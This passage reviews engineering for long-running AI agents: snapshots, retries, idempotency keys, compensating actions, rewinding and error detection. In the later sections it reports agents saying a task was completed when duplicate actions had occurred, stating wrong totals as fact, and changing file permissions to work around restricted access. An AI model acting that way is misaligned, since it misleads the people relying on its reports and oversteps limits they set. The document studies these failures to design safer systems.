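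DeltaBox, a system by Dong and colleagues, saves a checkpoint in about 11 milliseconds and restores one even faster. It keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process in memory and stores file changes in layers, so it can return to an earlier state by resuming the copy and switching layers. This took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B and 644 for CubeSandbox, which both restore an entire virtual machine. If DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen copy, it rebuilt the process from a saved image in 9.29 milliseconds.

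These figures apply when an agent returns to an earlier state on a machine that is still running. If the machine fails, a frozen copy in its memory is lost, and the new machine has to fetch the saved image from storage. Wu and colleagues measured something closer to that case by moving agents between machines after a warning. Not counting the wait for a new machine, saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds, which would be negligible in a 52-minute run.

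*Planarian* (2026), a more recent system, also saves processes and files together and works with different harnesses. But a snapshot can restore only what is inside the machine. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a write to a remote database requires the cooperation of the service that runs the database.

### Changing the code during a run

Engineers often want to update the harness while runs are in progress. With snapshots, the new code has to work with old state, and engineers may get no warning if the code misreads that state. In van Dongen's example, a tool rates the risk of a payment from 0 to 10, and a new version rates it from 0 to 100. An agent that received a score of 10 from the old tool and resumed with the new tool's description would treat a very suspicious payment as safe.

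Replay detects some changes to a program, but it stops the run when it does. *Workflow Non-deterministic errors*, from the documentation for Cadence (an engine closely related to Temporal), gives the example of a program that waits for an hour. If a programmer deletes the line with the timer while a run is waiting, the replayed program no longer starts the timer recorded in the log, and the engine reports an error. A reworded prompt might cause no error, since the steps and their order are the same. The finished steps would then reflect the old prompt, and the remaining steps would reflect the new one.

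Programmers have two main remedies. The first, which Temporal calls patching, is to keep both the old and new versions of the changed lines in the program, with a test that picks the right version for each run. Runs that passed the changed point under the old code follow the old lines when they replay, and others follow the new ones. Old branches have to stay in the program until the last run that needs them has ended, so they accumulate.

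The alternative is to let each run finish on the version that started it. Anthropic did much the same in 2025 when it gradually switched between versions of its Research system, a method it calls rainbow deployment. The name extends "blue-green" deployment, in which engineers keep two versions of a program and switch all users from one to the other. Agents may need more than two versions at once. For example, if engineers release a new version twice a day and a run can last three days, mostly spent waiting for someone's approval, up to seven may be in use.

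Before an update, LangGraph can also finish the current super-step, save a snapshot and shut down so that a later process can resume the run, but the saved state may still be incompatible with the new code. A stateless harness like the one in Managed Agents is easier to replace because the new version only has to be able to read the log.

Keeping runs on their original version also keeps that version's bugs. If the old harness sends emails twice, every run that started on it will continue to do so. The engineers then have to stop those runs or move them to the corrected code and risk a mismatch.

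## Retrying without repeating an action

A worker repeats a step when it takes over from a crashed worker, when a service is busy, or when a connection drops. In the battery run, only the dataset order and the email to the client are dangerous to repeat. For the other steps, the manager just has to avoid retrying too often.

### Retry rules

Under the rules in AWS's *Retry behavior*, new in 2026, the company's software retries after dropped connections, server errors and rate limits, but not after an invalid request or a refusal of access. Before retry number r, counting from 0, it waits for

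random(0, 1) × min(20 s, b × 2ʳ),

where b is 0.05 seconds for dropped connections and server errors and 1 second for rate limits. The doubling gives a struggling service time to recover. The random factor spreads the retries out. If a search service failed for a moment while 1,000 agents were using it, they would otherwise all return at the same instant and overload it again.

AWS allows three attempts by default, so a request that keeps hitting a rate limit waits twice, for an average of half a second and then one second. Longer waits are acceptable for a research agent whose steps take a minute.

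A limit on each request doesn't help much when every request is failing, so AWS also gives each client a retry budget of 500 tokens. A retry after a server error uses 14 tokens, which are returned if the retry works, and a request that succeeds the first time adds 1. In a complete outage, the tokens run out after 35 retries, and the client then reports failures immediately. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* favors such a budget over the circuit breaker that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, because a breaker switches the system between two modes, which makes testing hard and can delay recovery.

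An agent's run can have a simpler budget, a fixed number of retries for the whole run. If one step in twenty fails, a 120-step run needs about six retries, so a limit of 20 would rarely interfere with a healthy run. The manager has to save the retry count with the rest of the state, or every replacement worker will start with a full budget.

When several layers of software each retry a failed request, the attempts multiply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example with three layers that each make up to four attempts. A research agent can easily have three layers: the library that connects to a website, the harness, and the model, which may read an error message and call the tool again. With four attempts at each layer, one call becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. If each request times out after ten seconds, one unreachable website holds up a subagent for more than ten minutes.

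The Amazon Builders' Library advises retrying in only one layer. In an agent, that layer should probably be the harness, which can track the run's budget and identify read-only tools.

Automatic retries are dangerous for tools that take actions. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials in which agents used simulated services for billing, email and similar work, with faults injected around their actions. When a hidden software layer retried failed calls, the share of runs with injected faults in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer repeated the action before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

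*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with a rule that reissued any failed call up to three times. On tasks that the agents could complete when no fault occurred, they recovered 78% of the time if the fault came before the action took effect, but 21% of the time if the action took effect and only the reply was lost.

### The gap between acting and recording

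Suppose the harness orders the dataset at step 6, the seller charges the card, and the worker crashes before recording the confirmation. The new worker finds no result for step 6 and has to decide whether to order again.

Recording "ordered" before sending the order doesn't help, because a crash in between leaves a record of an order that never happened. Writing two entries, "about to order" and "ordered", is better, but after a crash the log may contain only the first, and the harness can't tell from it whether the order was sent. The charge for the order and the record of it are in separate systems, so the harness can't make both changes in a single operation.

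This is the output commit problem. A system can restore its own state after a crash, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, cite work on it from as early as 1985. The manager can choose between three guarantees:

| Guarantee | If a step has no recorded result | The consultant's order |
|---|---|---|
| At-most-once | The manager never repeats the step | Pays no more than once, but may get no dataset |
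| At-least-once | The manager repeats the step until it records a result | Gets the dataset, but may pay twice |
| Effectively-once | The manager repeats the request, and the seller ignores repeats | Gets the dataset and pays once |

An AWS toolkit for programs that replay recorded steps uses at-least-once execution by default, but a developer can choose at-most-once for a step. The toolkit then records the step's start before running it and reports an interruption if it later finds a start record without an end record. The at-most-once guarantee covers only a single attempt, so a retry rule that responds to the interruption will run the step again. To prevent this, the developer also has to turn off retries for that step.

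### How an agent loses its idempotency key

Effectively-once execution depends on the receiver recognising a repeated request, usually by an idempotency key. Senders to the payment company Stripe attach a unique key to each request and reuse it when they retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the older version of the company's API stores the first response under that key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error. On a repeat, the newer version tries to finish work that failed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a server error doesn't show whether the operation took effect, so the sender should find out before trying again with a new key.

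This protection can fail if the model writes the key. Suppose the model generates the reference "order-7f3a" at step 6. The order succeeds, but the worker then crashes and the manager restores a snapshot from step 5. The restored history doesn't include the order, so the model places it again with a new reference, perhaps "order-c219", because models rarely generate the same text twice. The seller now has two orders with different references and no reason to reject the second.

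Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent transferred money through a simulated bank that identified repeat transfers by their reference. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint just before the transfer led to a duplicate in all 10 trials, compared with none in 10 trials without a restore.

The test was small, and ten out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 70%. It also used only one model, simulated services and a checkpoint at the worst possible moment. But a stronger model would face the same difficulty, because its restored history would contain no record of the transfer.

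Agents seldom change a key while the first attempt is still in their history. Li examined 490 cases in which an agent repeated a request to a service that accepted keys while the original request might still take effect. The agent reused the original key in 432 cases, with no duplicates. It changed the key in only 2, and both produced a duplicate. In the other 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. The restore therefore seems to be the main cause of changed keys.

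Zheng and colleagues also list at least 45 reports of related faults across 12 agent frameworks and products. Users of CrewAI reported emails sent twice, and users of n8n, a workflow tool, reported repeated charges. Not every report involves a restore or a new key. In one from Cursor, a coding tool, the undo function reverted the work of unrelated agents. The list shows that problems with side effects are widespread, but not how many come from regenerated requests.

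### Keys that the harness controls

The strongest remedy is for the harness to create the key, provided that the receiver uses it to detect repeated requests. Temporal's *Activity Definition* recommends combining the identifiers of the run and the step. A replacement worker can then generate the same key for the dataset order, such as "run-381-step-6", without any record of the first attempt.

This fails if the restored model acts differently. It might place the order at step 7, which gives a new key, or order a different edition at step 6, which reuses the old key with changed details. Stripe, for example, rejects such a request. The harness should therefore save the whole request with its key before sending it, and after a crash resend that request without calling the model again.

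Some designs derive the key from the content of the request instead. Sah and colleagues do this in their benchmark and note that two identical calls within a task count as one. An agent meant to buy two licences with two identical orders would get only one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also adds the time to the key, rounded to a fixed period. With one-hour periods, an order sent at 13:59 and repeated at 14:01 would have two different keys. In both designs, a small change in the model's wording can also change the key.

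Idempotency keys prevent most duplicate actions when services accept them. When Li let every service accept keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Sah and colleagues had the software attach keys to every action. At first, only 3 of the 12 test services recognised the keys, and the two commercial models recovered from lost replies 33% of the time. When all 12 services recognised them, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared.

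When Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-part tasks partway through, such as uploading a file in pieces or changing the structure of a database, agents with keys never recovered. Checking the state before retrying helped on one of the four, a cloud deployment where the agent could see what was already in place and had a way to continue.

### A log of effects

Many services don't accept keys. Li's simulation, which follows common practice, includes 11 actions that would be duplicated if repeated, and only 2 of them accept keys. Other actions are safe to repeat without a key because the service checks a condition first. For example, a request to close a ticket only if it is open does nothing the second time. AWS recommends such conditional writes for changes to stored state.

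For other actions, the harness can keep a log and check it before acting. For example, it records an order before sending it and adds the seller's confirmation afterwards. If the model later requests the same order, the harness returns the logged confirmation and sends nothing. The log must be stored outside the state that a restore replaces, or the restore will erase the entry along with the order from the model's context.

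The harness also has to recognise an order that the model has reworded. Zheng and colleagues propose, but haven't implemented, using a small language model to compare a new call with the logged ones. It would compare the details that show what the call is meant to do, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignore others, such as reference numbers and times. If the calls matched, the harness would return the logged response. If they differed, it would block the new call until the agent explicitly started a separate branch of the run. A wrong comparison could block a legitimate payment or allow a duplicate. For an agent with only a few tools that have side effects, the harness could use a handwritten rule instead, such as treating any order for the same dataset as a repeat.

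If a log contains the order but no confirmation, it still can't show whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured how much this matters by crashing an agent system at chosen points. The full system, which combined a log, keys and a check with the outside service, produced no duplicates in 200 trials, while three simpler versions each produced 117. Without the check, the system still produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials where the crash came just after it.

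Xu's trials reused 24 constructed cases on one machine at a time, so they are better evidence of how the mechanisms differ than of how often real services fail. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Linux it handled 42 a second, which is more than enough for an agent that acts twice in 52 minutes. The log can also fail. When Xu prevented the system from saving the evidence of an action, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the system did not mark them as complete without it.

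### Asking the outside service

If a new worker can't tell whether an order went through, it can ask the seller for a list of recent purchases. If the order is listed, the worker adds the confirmation to the log. If not, it places the order again.

The six strongest models in Li's study, when instructed to act exactly once, repeated an action in only 0.5% of cases where its reply had been lost. But when a request timed out while still waiting in a queue and took effect later, the agents checked, found nothing and tried again, which produced duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs had duplicates. The agent saw no error in that case, so only a key sent with the first attempt could have prevented the duplicate.

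Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. When an order times out, either it never reached the seller or it is in a queue and will go through later. Until it does, the seller's list of orders looks the same in both cases. To finish the task in the first case, the agent must eventually order again, say after a time T. If the queued order takes longer than T to go through, the agent ends up with two orders.

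Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees that every request takes effect within a known time. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly-once success in 99% of runs, while waiting one minute gave 43%. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys attached by the harness gave 94% in a minute and a half.

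Waiting does little harm in the battery run because the planner doesn't need the dataset until the subagents have finished. The new worker can leave the order unresolved, continue with the research and check the seller's list about half an hour later.

An unreliable way to check for past actions can lead to more duplicates than no check at all. The strongest models produced duplicates in about 30% of runs with services that let them look up past actions but accepted no keys. The figure was 13% when they couldn't look anything up, because they usually asked a simulated operator for help. In a separate test, a software layer displayed a notice that it would verify each retry. One model, GPT-6 Sol, then asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

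The manager also can't rely on the agent's final report to reveal a duplicate. Across all the models in Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. The manager should therefore compare its log with the seller's records before it tells the consultant that everything went well.

### Holding irreversible actions to the end

A planner can also reduce the risk by leaving irreversible actions until late in the run. In the battery run, 114 steps follow the dataset order. If 1% of steps fail and the manager restarts the run after any failure, there is a 68% chance that one of these steps will fail and cause a second order. Placing the order after the research, at step 108, leaves 12 steps after it and lowers the chance to 11%.

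The harness can do something similar with the email by holding it in an outbox until it has saved the report and finished its checks. If a check finds a mistake, the harness can still discard the message. This doesn't work for an action whose result later steps need. The worker can also still crash after sending the email but before recording that it was sent, so the harness should attach a key if the email service accepts one.

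### Compensating actions

If an action still runs twice, the manager can try to reverse the duplicate. The usual method is the saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a long transaction split into smaller ones, each with a compensating action that can undo its effects.

The software runs the compensating actions in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then orders a dataset through it, the agent has to cancel the order before closing the account. *POLAR* describes two agent systems that use this approach. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it lays out the workflow, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a stack of every action the system has taken.

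Compensating for a repeated action is weaker than preventing it. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, since the customer still paid twice for a while. A refund request can time out like any other, so it needs its own key and log entry. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

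Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

*Planarian*, from September 2026, can undo an agent's changes to a database. It places a proxy between the agent and the database. When the agent requests a change, the proxy adds commands that save the old contents of the affected rows and the identifiers of any new ones. The database runs the change and the added commands as a single transaction, so neither can take effect without the other. To return to an earlier point, the proxy restores the old rows and deletes the new ones, starting with the latest change. It then restores the agent's own files and processes to the same point.

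This protection slows tasks only slightly. On 50 database tasks, including a return to an earlier state, Planarian added 3% to the total time. Each database call took 1.3 times as long, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. The overhead was 1% on nine system-administration tasks and under 3% on 16 software-building tasks, neither of which involved remote changes. All three tests replayed recorded requests from a model, so these figures measure the mechanism's overhead, not how well an agent uses it.

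The prototype can reverse changes only in SQL databases and rejects any request that it can't make reversible, so the harness would have to send the client's email by another route. The proxy logs a compensating action only after the change succeeds, so a crash between the two could leave a change without a log entry, although the saved rows would still be in the database.

Planarian's consistency guarantee also depends on nobody else changing the same data. If an agent corrects a price and a colleague then updates it, restoring the old row would erase both changes.

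## Choosing where to resume

A task manager that can restore any saved point in a run has to choose which one to resume from. After a crash, the newest is usually the right choice, because the crash did not damage the finished work. If the agent made a mistake, however, the newest saved point may be the worst choice, because it contains the mistake and any later work based on it.

### Saved states and eligible states

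*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version. The agent then saves an exploratory edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. Soon afterwards, a tool call fails and interrupts the run. Starting over would repeat the approved work in A, while restoring B, the newest checkpoint, would continue from a version that failed the check.

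They therefore distinguish saved states from eligible ones. A state is eligible if the current evidence and the rules for the run support continuing from it. Eligibility can change even when the saved file doesn't, for instance if A's approval expires before the run resumes.

The next action matters as well as the starting point. Starting point A may be sound, but retrying the failed call from there could repeat an external action. Zhang and Liu's design therefore chooses a starting point together with an action that the rules permit from it. If no such pair exists, the system stops or asks a person.

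Small controlled tests compared a rule that restores the newest checkpoint with one that restores the newest eligible checkpoint. In four scripted scenarios, the newest checkpoint was ineligible, and the first rule restored it every time. The same happened with 20 documents that a model had written and the system had saved to disk. Every run still ended with a valid document because a later repair fixed the defect, so checking only the final document would have missed the bad choice. These defects were easy to check for, such as a missing heading or citation, whereas a false statement about Japanese law could survive the later repairs.

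Another test measured whether the system stopped instead of resuming when it should. Each of six situations had three versions: the system should continue, the evidence for every starting point had expired, or an earlier action had an unknown outcome. In 36 runs, the system continued in the 12 where it should and stopped in the other 24. Without those 12 runs, a system that always stopped would get a perfect score.

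Zhang and Liu also tampered with the component that requests actions, so that the run used a wider list of permitted actions than the user intended. A checker that copied its rules from that component accepted the run, while one using a copy made before the component started rejected it, but only after the action had taken effect.

These tests show that software can enforce such rules and that a good final result can hide a violation. They don't show how often agents resume from bad states, because the researchers supplied the rules and constructed the cases. A manager for research agents would still need a way to judge whether a finding is sound.

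### When later work depends on the result

A restore can also go wrong when other parts of the run have already used the restored subtask's result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and the second picks a time and sends invitations. The first then turns out to have used an old copy of a calendar. The software can easily restore and rerun that subtask, but the new proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

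Their system, also called DART, saves checkpoints for each subtask. People specify in advance where a subtask can safely restart, what data it receives and passes on, and which of its effects rule out a rollback. A point within a subtask qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- DART can identify exactly which subtask it belongs to.
- The work up to that point is complete enough to hand over.
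- Restoring it would repeat only that subtask's own steps.
- The rules on effects allow the run to go back past it.

After a failure, DART looks for the newest checkpoint of the failed subtask that it can safely restore. It does not roll back to a checkpoint if finished work elsewhere has already used the subtask's output, or if an irreversible effect has occurred since that checkpoint. If no checkpoint is left, it runs the whole task again.

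Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks, with failures injected at tool calls. In cases where the run had committed work to preserve, DART always succeeded, whereas going back to the start of the failed subtask never did. DART typically repeated one or two actions, compared with about 16 to 29 for a complete rerun. In ordinary cases, it did about as well as simpler ways of restoring one subtask.

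They then repeated the comparison with a system built on LangGraph. In the scheduling case with committed work, its checkpoint restore failed and DART succeeded. Both worked in the corresponding navigation case. In an audit of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, seven because of effects and five because of dependent work. None of the 35 was unsafe, which is encouraging, but even a random sample of 35 with no failures would be consistent with a true rate of unsafe rollbacks of up to about 8%.

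DART handles only failures that produce a visible signal, so it wouldn't detect the false note about Japan. Its hand-written boundaries also suit a booking system better than a research agent that plans as it goes. Its fallback, a complete rerun, could send a second set of invitations in the scheduling task, although Yang and colleagues call a complete rerun always safe. When an irreversible action has already happened, the manager should ask a person before it reruns anything.

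A research agent can still use the rule about dependent work if each finding lists the earlier findings it relies on. If the subagents for China and the United States have compared those countries' rules with the supposed Japanese law, the manager can discard those comparisons along with the Japanese note and keep the German findings.

### Rewinding with a note

*AgentRewind* describes a system that lets the agent choose which checkpoint to return to. Each checkpoint saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder as they were at the same moment. The system stores the file copies in a separate Git repository, which keeps successive versions of files.

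The agent gets two extra tools. One lists earlier points in the run, with a summary of what happened at each. The other returns to a chosen point and requires the agent to write a note for its restored self, for example about which ideas proved wrong and what to try instead. The system then ends the current process, restores the files and the conversation, adds the notes from all failed attempts, and lets the model continue. It reads earlier responses and tool results from the log, so nothing before the chosen point runs again.

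To test this, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent can't see the checklist. When it submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row.

The order of the work can matter a great deal. In one assignment, the agent must recover colleagues' deleted work from a code repository and remove leaked passwords from the repository's history. If the agent removes the passwords first, it permanently destroys the deleted work.

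The table gives the share of tasks completed on MettleBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Strategy after a failed submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewind with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

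Rewinding helped modestly on short runs and much more on long ones. It also raised GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench by 23 and 16 percentage points in two other harnesses. With GPT-5.4 mini, however, the difference in completed tasks between rewinding and restarting was not statistically significant.

Terminal-Bench is probably a better guide to ordinary work than MettleBench, and rewinding beat continuing there by only about four tasks out of 89. The researchers who designed AgentRewind also built MettleBench, and its tasks include many operations that the usual tools can't undo, which is where rewinding helps most. Restarting beat continuing on one benchmark and lost to it on the other, so it isn't a dependable default.

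One assignment shows how the three strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files. Six were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

- **Continuing.** The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
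- **Restarting.** Each new attempt recovered the original files but lost the repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, the last attempt met 8 requirements.
- **Rewinding.** The agent made the same mistake with the setting, then went back to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, recovered the original files and had a note about the harmful setting. It met all 10.

The researchers also continued 50 dead-end runs twice each from identical copies, once with rewinding and once without. Both copies received a message saying that the run kept failing and that the agent should try a different approach. Rewinding raised the recovery rate from 8% to 30%, but still left 35 of the 50 runs stuck.

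GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench was 87.8% with the full system. Removing one part at a time lowered it to 65.9% when the conversation was not rewound, 51.2% without the note and 43.9% when the files were not rewound. The last two rates are below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds. If the system rewinds only the conversation, the model works from a history that no longer matches the files on disk. Without the note, the model returns to an old decision with no more information than it had the first time, and may well decide the same way.

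AgentRewind depends on an outside check to signal that a run is stuck. MettleBench provides one after every submission, but the consultant's agent has no program that can reject a report because its fourth legal claim is false. AgentRewind also restores only files in the working folder. It can't reverse a network request or restart a stopped program, and undoing a change to a remote service requires the compensating actions described earlier. The missing check is the more serious limit for a research agent because most of the agent's state is text.

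### Why a failed attempt should leave the context

Rewinding removes the failed attempt from the text the model receives, which is useful partly because models can make more mistakes after seeing their own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave it one word per turn and had it keep a running total. They replaced some of its earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

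Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped, but telling the model to check its earlier answers didn't reliably solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now run on reasoning models, so the effect may be less of a problem for them. However, Sinha and colleagues found similar patterns in records of failed agent runs, in about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates based on other researchers' annotations.

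A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, number a long series of records, and it never lost count in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Stating the correct count before each new message corrected the numbering within two steps in all 20 runs.

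*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues for clearing the context before every retry, using a model in which each step is more likely to fail if an earlier failed attempt is still in the context. The evidence for this model is weak. A commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas three independent attempts should have solved 98.6%. The model reproduces the 81.2% only because Yang chose its one unknown value to match that figure. Another agent, which started afresh each time, also fell short, solving 49.5% within five attempts when independence predicted 86.7%. The likely reason is that some problems are hard on every attempt.

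Deleting a failed tool call from an agent's context can make the agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When a failed call and its error message were in the history, the probability of choosing that call again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the call's text, regardless of what the message after it said. But deleting the call made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it in, because it restored the context that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

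This fits AgentRewind's poor results without its note, although much larger models may behave differently. The AgentRewind tests also ran GPT-5.4 at temperature zero, which makes a model more likely to repeat a choice when given the same context again.

When a single call fails, it can be better to leave it in place. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied how 13 open models received the same error. Removing the failed call caused severe problems with stopping in Llama models. Keeping it and adding a user message with advice avoided those problems, though this was not the best method for every model.

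A reasonable compromise is to keep an isolated error visible, with advice on what to do next, and to replace a whole failed branch with a note. The note should list any outside actions taken during the discarded steps, so the agent doesn't repeat them.

### Restarting because a run looks likely to fail

Some managers use a monitor that predicts whether a run will fail, and restart the run when the monitor raises an alarm. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that even an accurate monitor can do harm. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor flags a share τ of the attempts that would fail and, by mistake, a share φ of those that would succeed. Restarting every flagged attempt changes the success rate by

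(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it turns into failures. Suppose half the attempts would succeed without a restart, and the monitor is right about 90% of those and 90% of the rest. If a fresh attempt has an 80% chance of success, restarting the attempts flagged as failing raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. If too little budget is left for a fresh attempt to succeed, restarting them lowers the rate by 5 points.

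Jain and Vedam also tested a simple time limit on an agent fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent had 30 model calls and started again if it had not fixed the bug after 16. They estimated that this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.29 points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate by 42.29 points, because that model often needed more than 16 calls.

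In a separate test, clearing the conversation after three invalid responses in a row but keeping the files produced no successes in 20 attempts, compared with one in 20 without clearing, and cost 56.7% more. The samples are small, but the result agrees with the AgentRewind finding that restoring the conversation without the files doesn't help.

### Resume, rewind, restart or stop

The table turns these findings into a rule for the task manager. The conditions for stopping take priority over the others.

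| Choice | When to use it | What to do first | Example from the battery run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume from the newest state | A crash or lost connection interrupted the run, and the saved work has failed no check | Find out whether any unfinished action took effect | The worker crashes during the South Korean search at step 73 |
| Rewind to an earlier state | A check finds a mistake, and an eligible state from before the mistake exists | Discard work that used the mistake, restore files and conversation together, and add a note | A check finds that the Japanese law is only a draft |
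| Restart from the beginning | The original plan is wrong or no eligible state remains, and a fresh attempt has a good chance within the remaining budget | Keep the notes and the log of outside actions | The planner has researched car batteries for a client that makes phones |
| Stop and ask a person | The agent lacks permission, an irreversible action has an unknown outcome, or the run has reached its limit on recovery attempts | Save the state and list what is unresolved | The seller can't confirm whether it received the dataset order |

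## Relying on the model to notice and repair its errors

A task manager can rewind past a mistake only after something has detected it, and the simplest option is to rely on the model itself. Developers count on models to change course when a tool reports a failure and to find their own mistakes when no error was raised. In tests from 2026, models often worked around failures that a tool reported but rarely found and repaired their own silent errors.

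### Adapting to a reported failure

Anthropic reported in 2025 that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well", but published no figures for this approach. Its Research system combines the approach with ordinary retries and checkpoints.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with 4,450 functions for querying databases and 830 questions, each of which could be answered in at least two ways. The software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned a message telling it to try a different one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o.

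The agents' main difficulty was finding a substitute. In more than half of the failed runs, a suitable function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 had only the three relevant functions in its prompt, disabling one did little harm. A harness can therefore help by naming alternatives in the error message. Qwen 2.5 also tended to keep trying when no function could answer the question, which is another reason to limit the number of steps. These models are now several generations old.

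In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 multi-step tasks. In each faulty run, a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed, or a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate was about 59% after timeouts and renamed parameters, which is within the normal variation, but 39.9% after a tool disappeared. Agents seem to cope well when a retry or a small correction is enough, and much less well when they need to find another way to do the task.

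An agent may also work around a failure when it should stop. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made some files unreadable by changing their permissions. When they let agents change the permissions back, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in the test, but on a real system somebody may have restricted the file on purpose. The harness should refer a refusal of access to a person instead of letting the agent work around it.

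### Wrong results without an error message

When a tool returned a plausible wrong value, Kraishan's agents treated it as a problem in only 58.8% of trials. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so the 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values. Telling the agent in the prompt to check every result made no difference for the two Claude models that received this instruction.

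Reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, changed their next action more often, and recovered about equally often. Faults counted as noticed only if the agent mentioned them, which may explain part of the difference in flagging.

The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the software, mainly because agents often read such a value without storing it. A research agent lacks this protection, since whatever it reads goes into the report.

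Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents report after a fault. They ran four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases, totaling 2,100 runs with faults. Between 6% and 26% of each model's runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Incomplete data led to such answers most often, at a rate of 38.3%. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

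Telling agents never to invent a value reduced wrong answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help with incomplete data. The agent with the revenue table had correctly added up the rows it received, without inventing anything.

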